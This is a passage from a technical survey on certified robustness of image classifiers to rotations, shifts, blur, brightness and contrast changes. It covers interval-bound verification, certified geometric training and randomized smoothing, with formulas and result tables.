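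With interval bounds, splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces eventually stopped increasing the number of certified images. On CIFAR-10, the Fast Geometric Verifier certified 23 images with a million pieces and 23 with ten million, which took 443 seconds per image. In exact arithmetic, small enough pieces would certify every image whose margin stays above zero, because the intervals shrink towards single values. Rounding is a likely reason for the plateau. In the single-precision numbers that GPU programs commonly use, a rotation by two millionths of a degree moves even a corner pixel by less than the gap between neighbouring representable coordinates.

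Super-DeepG and the Fast Geometric Verifier certify nearly the same share of images on networks trained for interval bounds. Both certified about 63% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, taking about one second per image. On MNIST, both certified 94%, but the Fast Geometric Verifier was about 85 times faster. The two also came close for some transformations on the TinyImageNet network, which did not have such training. For scaling by up to 2%, Super-DeepG certified 36% and the Fast Geometric Verifier 35%. For shear by up to 2%, the figures were 48% and 47%.

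The absolute figures are uncertain because each sample had only 100 images. As estimates for the full test set, a result of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 18% has one of about 8. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same images. On TinyImageNet, where 18% of the images were certified, another 41 were classified correctly but not certified, and the experiment does not show how many of those the network would get wrong when transformed.

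Large networks and combined transformations remain difficult. When Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of up to 2° on a residual network with 312,000 neurons, computing the pixel lines took about 25 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 528. Computing the lines faster would therefore have saved at most 5% of the total time.

Super-DeepG's grid of midpoints also grows quickly with the number of parameters. At 250 values per parameter, a shift in two directions needs 62,500 midpoints and a transformation with four parameters needs 3.9 billion, for every pixel and every piece. Cohen and colleagues describe the formulas for several parameters but report results only for rotation, scaling, shear and shifts, each applied alone.

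## Training a network so that it can be certified

The verifiers described so far do not change the network. Certified training changes it so that loose bounds, which are quick to compute, are enough to prove it correct. During training, the program runs a verifier on the images and adjusts the network to reduce the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Why resistance to attacks is not enough

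Attack-based training adjusts the weights using particular transformed images that cause high loss, but a proof has to cover everything inside the verifier's bounds, including images and intermediate values that no transformation produces. A network can therefore classify an image correctly by a wide margin at every rotation angle and still fail certification.

The small network from the discussion of interval bounds shows how training can close this gap. Let its margin be

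1 − a·ReLU(y) − a·ReLU(−y),

where y lies between −0.6 and 0.6 and a is a weight that training can change. With a = 1, the lowest margin an attack can find is 0.4, but interval bounds give −0.2. With two labels the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.51 for the attack and 0.80 for the bound. Lowering a reduces both, but at a = 1 the loss on the bound falls almost three times as fast. At a = 0.8 the bound reaches 0.04 and the proof succeeds.

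Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture in four ways and certified each network with their interval-based Fast Geometric Verifier. The figures are percentages of the full test sets.

| Training | MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 99.4 | 0 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| Random transformations, then a pixel-noise attack | 99.4 | 0 | 76.7 | 38.8 |
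| Random transformations, then interval bounds for pixel noise | 98.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Certified Geometric Training | 99.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

A network with zero certified images may still classify shifted digits correctly. DeepG, which uses tighter pixel bounds, certified 77 of 100 images for an attack-trained MNIST network over the same shifts.

Stronger verifiers can also fail on attack-trained networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel noise of up to 2/255. The network withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.4% of test images, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could certify a fifth of all images would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

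### Certified Geometric Training

The last row of the table lists a method that Yang and colleagues presented in 2023. It runs their verifier during training. The verifier bounds each label's score over one piece of the parameter range, and the program forms a worst-case output f̂ from the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bounds for all the others.

Suppose the correct label's score lies between 2.0 and 3.0 and its only rival's lies between 1.0 and 2.5. In the worst case, the correct label scores 2.0 and the rival scores 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. This is a proven upper bound on the loss of every image in the piece, and training aims to lower it.

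The ideal loss covers all N pieces of the range:

w · loss(f(x), y) + (1 − w)/N · [ loss(f̂(X₁), y) + … + loss(f̂(X_N), y) ],

where Xᵢ holds the pixel intervals for piece i and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues write this weight as κ.

Computing this sum takes too long. For training on CIFAR-10 with rotations within ±10°, the range was divided into 20,000 pieces, each 0.001° wide. Bounding one piece per image raised the time for one pass through the training data from 5.1 to 6.1 seconds, so bounding all of them would add more than five hours to every pass.

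The practical loss uses one random piece. For each batch of images, the program draws a parameter k from the range and computes

w · loss(f(φ(x, k)), y) + (1 − w) · loss(f̂(X), y),

where X now holds the pixel intervals for all parameters from k − ν to k + ν. The clean term has changed too, since it now uses the transformed image. With several parameters, ν contains a separate half-width for each.

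Training uses only the ordinary loss at first, for 30 of the 120 passes on CIFAR-10. The weight w then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while ν grows from zero to its final size. In the CIFAR-10 rotation experiment, training therefore uses at most 90 intervals of 0.001° per image, which together cover less than half a percent of the range. The method relies on the network generalising from these intervals to the rest. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which checks every piece of the range after training.

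Yang and colleagues choose ν based on the width of the pixel intervals it produces. They apply ten random parameters to the training images and shrink ν until the widest interval in an image is, on average, close to the amounts of pixel noise common in other certified training, such as 4/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This takes less than a minute and involves no training. They then train a network, check it on a held-out fifth of the training data, and reduce ν further if the results are poor.

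### Results on digits and photographs

The next table compares this method with the best earlier combination, attack-based training followed by certification with DeepG. The attack-based networks trained on randomly transformed images with adversarial pixel noise. DeepG was slow, so its certified figures come from 100 images, while the other figures come from all 10,000. Brightness changes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

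| Data and range | Attack training and DeepG: clean | Certified | Certified Geometric Training: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1 | 86.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3 | 34.0 | 99.1 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 68.5 | 39.0 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
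| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 71.3 | 42.3 |

On the 100 images that DeepG used, the new method matched DeepG's certified accuracy of 65% for CIFAR-10 rotation, and its clean accuracy was nine points higher. It also cut certification time from 78 seconds per image to about half a second.

The largest gain is on MNIST with contrast and brightness changes included, where certified accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.6%. The photometric changes in the CIFAR-10 combination are tiny by comparison, with a brightness change of 0.001, or about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

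On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a WideResNet (a large residual network) reached 32.2% clean accuracy and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations within ±5°. A seven-layer network reached 26.0% clean and 13.1% certified accuracy. Shears and changes of scale, both within ±2%, were easier to certify than the rotations. The WideResNet's certified accuracy was 25.7% for shears and 21.3% for changes of scale.

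### A network that steers a car

A steering network returns an angle instead of a label, so there is no margin to keep positive. Yang and colleagues bound the angle itself. Their regression loss treats both ends of the certified interval as predictions and pulls them towards the true angle:

w · loss(f(φ(x, k)), y) + (1 − w) · ½ · [ loss(lower end, y) + loss(upper end, y) ],

with the squared error as the loss. If the true angle is 10° and the interval runs from 8° to 13°, the second part is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 before weighting. The minimum, zero, requires both ends to coincide with the true angle.

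They applied this loss to driving scenes from Udacity's self-driving car dataset, using a network design Nvidia published in 2016. The inputs were colour images of 66 × 200 pixels, rotated by up to 2° in either direction. One comparison network trained on randomly rotated images with the ordinary squared error. Another added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. For certification, the verifier split the rotation range into 4,000 pieces and took the smallest interval containing the bounds from all of them.

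| Training | Mean error | Certified mean error | Width of certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified Geometric Training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For the ordinary network, the verifier could not exclude any angle between −90° and 90°. The figure of 97.56° therefore shows that interval bounds are useless on that network, but it is almost no evidence of how the network behaves on rotated images, where its output may be quite steady. With certified training, the same verifier, also taking 0.11 seconds per image, confined the output to an interval about 5° wide.

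Certified training also lowered the error on the original images from 6.07° to 5.36°. Yang and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. Dropout, which is also used to reduce overfitting, lowered the error even more on its own, which supports this explanation. They did not test the two methods together.

The certified mean error is the mean error of the intervals' lower ends or of their upper ends, whichever is larger. The end further from the truth varies by image, so averaging the error of the worse end for each image gives at least 8.05° and, given the width of the intervals, at most about 10.8°. Individual images can have much larger errors, and none of these figures measures how errors add up as a car moves.

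### The cost in clean accuracy

On MNIST, certified training barely lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 rotation, it lowered clean accuracy from 83.7% with random augmentation to 80.5%. Training with interval bounds for pixel noise of 2/255 lowered it to 62.2%. Those noise intervals are nearly 60 times as wide as the average pixel interval in the geometric training, which probably explains most of the additional loss in accuracy.

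Interval width also matters within the method. For CIFAR-10 networks facing rotation and shear, Yang and colleagues varied ν and kept the certification pieces the same:

| Training interval | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in certification | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| Main experiment | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| Largest tested | 66.6 | 50.8 |

As the intervals widen, certified accuracy first rises while clean accuracy falls, and then both fall. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy for scaling kept rising over the interval sizes tested, from 9.4% to 16.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 28.5% to 25.2%.

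Research on pixel noise gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost when the permitted change is large. Melis and colleagues trained certifiable CIFAR-10 networks to imitate attack-trained ones of the same architecture. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88.7% to 79.2% for noise of 2/255 and from 73.6% to 53.7% for 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell much less, by 4 and 5 points.

Some of the reported drop in accuracy may come from poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, again for pixel noise, and looked for the best clean accuracy at each level of certified accuracy. One older method gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published result. One of the most important changes was to shift from clean to certified loss more slowly and less completely.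 Yang and colleagues used a single schedule for their classifiers, with w ending at 0.5, so their loss may give better results with more tuning. Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images, which made published results look better than they were.

### Dependence on the verifier

Certified training prepares a network for a particular kind of bound. Tighter bounds can certify networks without this preparation, as Super-DeepG did for the attack-trained CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, using 1° pieces instead of 6° pieces raises the figure for attack-based training from the 86% in the table of results to 98%. This is higher than the 94.2% from certified training, although the samples differ.

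The results on TinyImageNet are less favourable to certified training. The table compares the certified accuracies (in %) with those that Cohen and colleagues obtained on the competition network, which had 59% clean accuracy and no geometric training.

| Range | Seven-layer network, certified training | WideResNet, certified training | Competition network (100 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 13.1 | 17.4 | 18 |
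| Scaling ±2% | 15.2 | 21.3 | 36 |
| Shear ±2% | 18.7 | 25.7 | 48 |

For scaling and shear, the competition network is ahead by more than the sampling error. Even the Fast Geometric Verifier came within a point of Super-DeepG on that network, but it needed 9 to 13 seconds per image, compared with about 0.06 seconds for the seven-layer network with certified training. The networks also differ in other ways, and the competition network may have been trained against pixel noise. Still, a verifier can certify more images on a more accurate network, even if each proof takes longer, than on a network trained for fast proofs.

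For the networks with certified training, Cohen and colleagues chose the piece sizes to make the results of Super-DeepG and the Fast Geometric Verifier match, so that they could compare running times. The close match therefore does not show whether tighter bounds could certify more images on these networks.

Tighter bounds do not necessarily help during training. Melis and colleagues note that training with linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals. One possible reason they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

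### Certified training since 2023

Most certified-training research from 2025 and 2026 addresses pixel noise, and little of it concerns geometric or photometric changes. The leading methods for pixel noise now combine the loss on an attacked image with the loss on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, Melis and colleagues found that this combination raised certified accuracy from 56.0% with interval bounds alone to 65.1%, and clean accuracy from 67.5% to 79.2%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%. The same approach could be tried on rotations by searching for the most damaging angle and using the image rotated by that angle as the attacked image, but neither Melis and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues tested geometric changes.

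Training against pixel noise by itself provides some protection against geometric transformations. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks to be certifiable against noise limited at each pixel, noise limited in overall size, or both. They then ran the Fast Geometric Verifier on these networks. The last row repeats the results of Certified Geometric Training, which used a separate network for each range.

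| Training | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | Scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise limited per pixel | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| Noise limited overall | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both kinds of noise | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| Certified Geometric Training | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.3 |

Training on both kinds of noise gave the best average among the noise-trained networks, but remained 10 to 28 points below training on the transformations themselves. The zeros are probably due to the width of the pixel intervals. With the piece sizes that Yang and colleagues used, the average interval is about 0.00005 for the rotation and about 100 times as wide for the two combinations.

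Robotics provides a rare recent example of a training loss that includes bounds for a geometric change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, studied robot arms whose fixed camera may have moved slightly. The part of the network that processes images was too large to bound, so they froze it and reduced its output to a short list of numbers. They measured how far camera shifts moved these numbers in 180 recorded situations and chose a set large enough to cover 95% of the cases.

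During training, the program carries this set through the small network that chooses the robot's movements. The loss is

imitation loss + λ · max(0, width of the resulting set of movements − target width),

where the first term measures how far the robot departs from demonstrated movements, and λ grows for as long as the average width exceeds the target. This training reduced how far a camera shift could change the robot's movements while preserving its ability to complete tasks. Training on individual adversarial examples left larger changes. Because the bounds do not cover the frozen part, Huang and colleagues derive their final guarantee from randomly sampled camera positions, and it holds with a stated probability for a new position drawn from the same distribution.

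## Smoothing over brightness, contrast, blur and shifts

Randomized smoothing derives its guarantee from random samples and needs no bounds on any part of a network. It turns the original network, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier on many randomly changed copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Engstrom and colleagues used such a vote to raise accuracy, without a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change an image before the result of the vote can change. (This is a different Cohen from the one behind Super-DeepG.)

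### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies to which the base classifier gives label A, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image closer to the original than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. If the share of the second most frequent label is known to be at most q, the radius becomes (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q = 1 − p simplifies this to σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

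The proof is based on the worst base classifier with vote share p. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and it lowers the vote share most when all the base classifier's errors lie beyond a flat boundary that the cloud moves straight towards. An attack of size d then lowers the vote share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other base classifier that starts with vote share p keeps at least this much under the same attack. The worst one fails just beyond R, so the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius.

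A program cannot test all possible noisy copies, so it estimates p. It runs the base classifier on 100 copies to guess the label, then on 100,000 new ones to compute a lower limit for p. This limit has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the limit is one half or less, the program abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the limit is only 99.993%, so the certified radius never exceeds about 3.8σ.

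The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the classifier can be any size. With a ResNet-50, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet images for a radius of 0.5. This radius covers a brightness change of only about 0.0013, because changing the brightness shifts all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Raising every value by 0.4 moves the image by a distance of 155.

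### Random transformations in place of pixel noise

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) randomly samples a transformation's parameters instead of adding random noise to each pixel. To protect against brightness changes, it brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount, runs the base classifier, and repeats this many times. The guarantee then applies to the brightness parameter, however much the pixel values change.

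This works directly for transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable. A transformation φ is resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(α, β)).

The combined parameter γ must vary smoothly with β, and different values of β must give different values of γ. If γ(α, β) = α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is additive, since raising every pixel by 0.1 and then by 0.2 raises it by 0.3.

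If an attacker brightens an image by α, the smoothed classifier adds its own random change ε, so the base classifier receives the original image brightened by α + ε. The attack only shifts the distribution of the random parameter. The proof therefore only requires comparing two distributions of a single number, the brightness change, without considering the attacked image's pixels.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any distribution of the random parameter. Let ξ(p) be the lowest vote share a label can have on the attacked image if its share on the original is at least p. The smoothed classifier keeps its label if

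ξ(p) + ξ(1 − q) > 1,

where q again limits the share of the second label. For an additive transformation with Gaussian noise, this gives the same radius as before, but measured in units of the parameter. With several parameters αᵢ and noise levels σᵢ, the condition with q = 1 − p is

√( Σ (αᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With brightness noise of 0.3, a 95% vote share for the correct label certifies changes of up to 0.3 × 1.645 = 0.49. A 90% share certifies only 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38, so certifying changes of up to 0.40 requires a share above 90.9%. In the worst case for a 95% share, the base classifier is wrong on every copy brightened by more than 0.49 and right on all the others. If an attacker brightens the image by 0.40, the classifier is then wrong whenever the noise adds more than 0.09, and the correct label keeps 62% of the votes. In the worst case for a 90% share, the same attack reduces the correct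 label's share to 48%.

Larger noise lowers the vote share needed for the target, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 70.2% of images for brightness changes of up to 0.40 with noise of 0.3, 70.0% with noise of 0.4 and 67.6% with noise of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.4% over the same range, so the noise level matters little for brightness.

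The base classifier has to classify randomly transformed images well, so Li and colleagues train it on such images, usually drawing the transformations from the same distribution as in the vote. They also add a penalty for inconsistent predictions. For ImageNet, they trained an existing ResNet-50 for only two more passes through the data.

### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. Its parameter is the squared width of that curve. Blurring with parameter α and then with β equals blurring once with α + β, so blur is additive. Unlike the brightness parameter, the blur parameter cannot be negative, because blurring an image again never sharpens it.

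Li and colleagues therefore draw the random blur from distributions of positive numbers, and the exponential distribution gave the best results. Let m be its mean. After an attack of strength α, the total blur is always at least α, and every strength above α is e^(α/m) times as likely as before. The share of errors, 1 − p, can therefore grow to at most (1 − p)·e^(α/m). The correct label keeps its majority if

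α < m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) ).

With m = 10, a vote share of 0.99 certifies blur up to 39.1, while 0.98 certifies blur up to 32.2. The target in the ImageNet experiments was 36, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels.

A folded Gaussian distribution keeps only the absolute value of Gaussian noise. With this distribution, an attack multiplies the likelihood of strong blurs by a larger factor than that of weak blurs, so a few errors at strong blurs can gain a large share of the vote. The table gives the certified radius from the published formulas when every distribution has a variance of 1.

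| Vote share | Exponential | Folded Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.30 | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.15 | 1.70 |

The exponential distribution has an advantage only for vote shares above about 90%, but a large radius requires such shares. The formulas also assume that the base classifier does equally well under each kind of noise. In experiments with equal variances, exponential noise gave the largest average radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

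The amount of noise matters much more for blur than for brightness. For the blur target of 36 on ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified no images with a mean noise of 5, 51.6% with 10 and 48.4% with 20. With a mean of 5, fewer than one training image in a thousand has a blur above 36, so the network hardly learns to recognise such images. Clean accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.2% and then 53.2% as the mean increased.

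### Whole-pixel shifts

For translation, the program draws a horizontal and a vertical shift from a Gaussian distribution and rounds each to a whole number of pixels, so it doesn't need to interpolate. Li and colleagues fill the empty edge with a mirror image of the picture and treat the resulting transformation as additive. They note that black padding would break this property, because a later shift cannot bring back content that has left the frame.

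Ordinary mirror padding has the same problem. Shifting a row of four pixels with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 right by one pixel gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, and shifting that left by one gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3. If the transformation were additive, the two shifts would cancel and restore the 0.4. The argument for mirror padding therefore has a gap. Translation is exactly additive if the pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, and the translation results count as certificates only if the program wraps the image around in this way.

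The goal on ImageNet was to certify images against any shift of up to 100 pixels. Noise of 20 pixels could not certify any images, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes is 3.8 × 20 = 76 pixels. Noise of 30 pixels certified 50.0% of images, which Li and colleagues report as their main result, and noise of 40 pixels certified 55.4%.

Enumeration is a serious alternative to smoothing for shifts. There are 31,417 whole-pixel shifts of at most 100 pixels, so testing them all takes fewer network evaluations than smoothing's 100,000 votes. Enumeration also works with any padding and gives a deterministic certificate. Pei and colleagues introduced the method with VeriVis, and Li and colleagues applied it to their own trained networks. It certified 43.2% of the ImageNet images, compared with 50.0% for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 20 pixels, enumeration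 certified 65.0% and smoothing 80.8%. Enumeration likely certifies fewer images because a single wrong answer rules out a certificate, whereas smoothing's vote tolerates isolated errors.

### Brightness and contrast together

Li and colleagues define the combined change as e^k·(x + b), where b is the brightness change and e^k the contrast factor. If an attacker applies (k, b) and the smoothed classifier then draws (k′, b′), the base classifier receives

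e^k′ · ( e^k·(x + b) + b′ ) = e^(k + k′) · ( x + b + e^(−k)·b′ ).

The two contrast parameters add, but the random brightness change b′ is now multiplied by e^(−k). The transformation is still resolvable but not additive. An attacker who lowers the contrast to 0.8 of the original makes the random brightness changes 1.25 times as large relative to the original image. The attack therefore changes the width of the distribution as well as its centre, but the Gaussian radius applies only to a change of the centre.

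An extra lemma deals with the width first. If the correct label has vote share p and the attacker lowers the contrast, its share under the wider distribution is at least

p̃ = 2Φ( e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2) ) − 1.

A similar formula covers higher contrast. The second step uses p̃ in the condition for two Gaussian parameters:

√( (k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)·τ))² ) < Φ⁻¹(p̃),

where σ and τ are the noise levels for contrast and brightness. Let both be 0.4, let the vote share be 0.95, and suppose the attacker lowers the contrast to 0.8 and raises the brightness by 0.2. The lemma reduces the share from 0.95 to 0.883, so the right side is 1.19 instead of 1.645. The left side is 0.69, and the certificate holds.

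This calculation covers one attack. To certify a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness changes, Li and colleagues make the condition slightly stricter, so that it gets harder to satisfy as either change grows. They then only need to check the largest brightness change together with the largest and the smallest contrast.

According to Li and colleagues, adding blur and translation to brightness and contrast still gives a resolvable transformation, with five parameters. They use exponential noise for the blur parameter and Gaussian noise for the other four. The gap in the argument for mirror padding also affects this combination.

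### Gamma correction and a more general method

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power. With values between 0 and 1, a power of 2 turns 0.25 into 0.0625 and darkens the image, while a power of 0.5 turns 0.25 into 0.5. Black and white stay the same. Applying powers α and β in turn gives x^(αβ). Because the powers multiply, their logarithms add, so the proof for additive transformations applies to the logarithms. If the logarithm of the random power is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, a vote share of 0.95 certifies powers between 0.61 and 1.64.

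In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) gave what they believe to be the first certificates for gamma correction. They compared several distributions and found that the asymmetric Rayleigh distribution gave better certificates for some powers.

Stored images complicate the proof because they usually have only 256 brightness levels. Gamma correction with an exponent of 2 turns levels 0 to 11 black after rounding, and no later correction can separate them again. Two corrections in a row are therefore no longer exactly equal to a single one. According to *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023), Muravev and Petiushko accounted for this rounding when they assessed their certificates.

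Korzh and colleagues developed a method that covers any combination of resolvable transformations without needing a new lemma for each. It calculates how fast the vote share can fall as the parameters move away from "no change", then adds up the possible loss along a path to the attacker's parameters. For a single Gaussian parameter, it reproduces the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In other cases, a program estimates the rate from samples. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, with 1,000 votes per image.

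| Transformation and range | General Lipschitz | TSS | Muravev and Petiushko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | not tested |
| Gamma, power 1 to 2 | 66 | not tested | 54 |
| Gamma, power 0.5 to 1 | 66 | not tested | 61 |
| Contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62 | 59 | not tested |
| Brightness ±0.2, shifts ±56 pixels | 46 | 2 | not tested |
| Contrast factor 0.8 to 1.2, shifts ±25 pixels | 9 | not tested | not tested |

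The differences for brightness and contrast are within the sampling error. The figure in the last row is low because the random changes were often too strong for the correct label to get half the votes. The numerical estimates also weaken the guarantee, because the stated error of 0.1% covers only the estimate of the vote share and excludes errors in the estimated rate. Korzh and colleagues report that the latter errors are small when the program uses enough samples.

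### Over-bright pixels

A camera or an image file cannot store values above white, so it clips them to 1. Li and colleagues omit this clipping, so their brightness change can turn a pixel of 0.9 into 1.3, and a later change of −0.4 restores it to 0.9.

With clipping, the proof no longer works because the attack does more than shift the distribution of the random parameter. If the attacker raises a pixel of 0.9 by 0.4, the stored value is 1, and a random change of −0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. A pixel of 0.7 also becomes 1, and no later change can separate the two. The same increase clips every pixel above 0.6, so the certificate does not apply to an ordinary photograph that bright light has washed out.

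The proof still holds if clipping happens only after the random change, because clipping can then count as the first step of the base classifier, and the theorem allows any base classifier. The smoothed classifier must therefore receive unclipped values, for example from a sensor with a wide enough range.

Li and colleagues suggest including clipping by treating the two cut-off values as additional parameters and smoothing over them too, but they report no results for this. The idea also conflicts with their definition, which requires different random parameters to give different combined parameters. Once pixel values have been clipped to the range from 0 to 1, clipping them again at 1.1 or 1.2 changes nothing, so different parameters can have the same effect. Semantify-NN includes clipping exactly, but its published results come from much smaller networks.

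### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested networks on 500 ImageNet images. The undefended network is a ResNet-50 with 74.4% clean accuracy. The attacks start from up to 100 random parameters, sampled more often near the ends of the range. Some attacks then search nearby for parameters that give a higher loss. All figures are percentages.

| Transformation and range | Smoothed: clean | Certified | Smoothed: attacked | Undefended: attacked |
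|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 72.2 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur up to 36 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shifts up to 100 pixels | 73.0 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Blur up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 61.6 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |

For brightness, smoothing lowered clean accuracy by about two points, and nearly every image that survived the attacks was also certified. For blur, it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. For shifts, certified accuracy was 19 points below accuracy under attack. The noise level explains part of this gap, since certified accuracy was five points higher with noise of 40 pixels instead. With 500 images, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

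The comparison with the undefended network probably overstates the benefit for brightness and contrast. The transformation does not clip pixel values, so that network received values below 0 and above 1, which do not occur in its training data or in stored photographs.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified 82.4% of images against combined brightness and contrast changes within 40%, while the deterministic tool DeepG certified none within 30%. However, the two methods were tested on different networks, and the one used with DeepG was not trained on such changes.

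### The confidence level and the cost

Each certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a system that runs the base classifier once per image gets no guarantee. The theorem also describes an ideal vote over all possible random changes, whereas a deployed system counts a limited number of votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter handle this with a statistical test that returns the leading label only if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and abstains otherwise. This keeps the probability of returning a different label from the ideal vote below 0.1%.

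An attacker can exploit the abstentions. In the brightness example, an attack of 0.40 can reduce the correct label's share from 95% to 62% without invalidating the certificate. The leading label needs at least 67 of 100 votes to pass the test, so the program would abstain about four times out of five. With 1,000 votes, it would almost never abstain. On ordinary ImageNet images with pixel noise, the program abstained on 12% with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

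Certification needs many more votes than prediction, because a large radius requires a vote share close to 1 and a precise estimate of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 votes and 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. Li and colleagues also used 100,000 votes to certify each image. On a single GPU, this took about 45 seconds for brightness or blur, 162 for shifts and 326 for brightness and contrast together. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 votes and took about 3 seconds per image for most transformations.

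Fewer votes give a smaller radius. If 95% of the sampled copies receive the correct label under brightness noise of 0.3, 100,000 votes certify a change of 0.49 and 1,000 votes certify about 0.43. A system could certify each new image before acting on it, but at these speeds this is practical only when decisions can wait for seconds or minutes. Otherwise, certified accuracy on test images estimates how often the guarantee would hold for similar images, but does not show which of those images it covers.

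## Smoothing over rotation and scaling

The proof for brightness works because two brightness changes in a row equal a single one. Rotation and scaling of a stored image lack this property because each transformation interpolates pixel values. For example, rotating a photograph twice by 15° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°, because interpolating twice blurs the picture more.

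Shifting a row of pixels shows the effect in numbers:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift of half a pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After two shifts of half a pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After one shift of a whole pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows would have to agree for the simple proof to hold, but the distance between them is 0.61.

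If an attacker rotates an image and the smoothed classifier then rotates it again by a random angle, the base classifier receives images that never occur in the vote on the original. A high vote share on the original therefore guarantees nothing about the attacked image. Rotating the attacked image back does not help because it does not restore the original pixels.

### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

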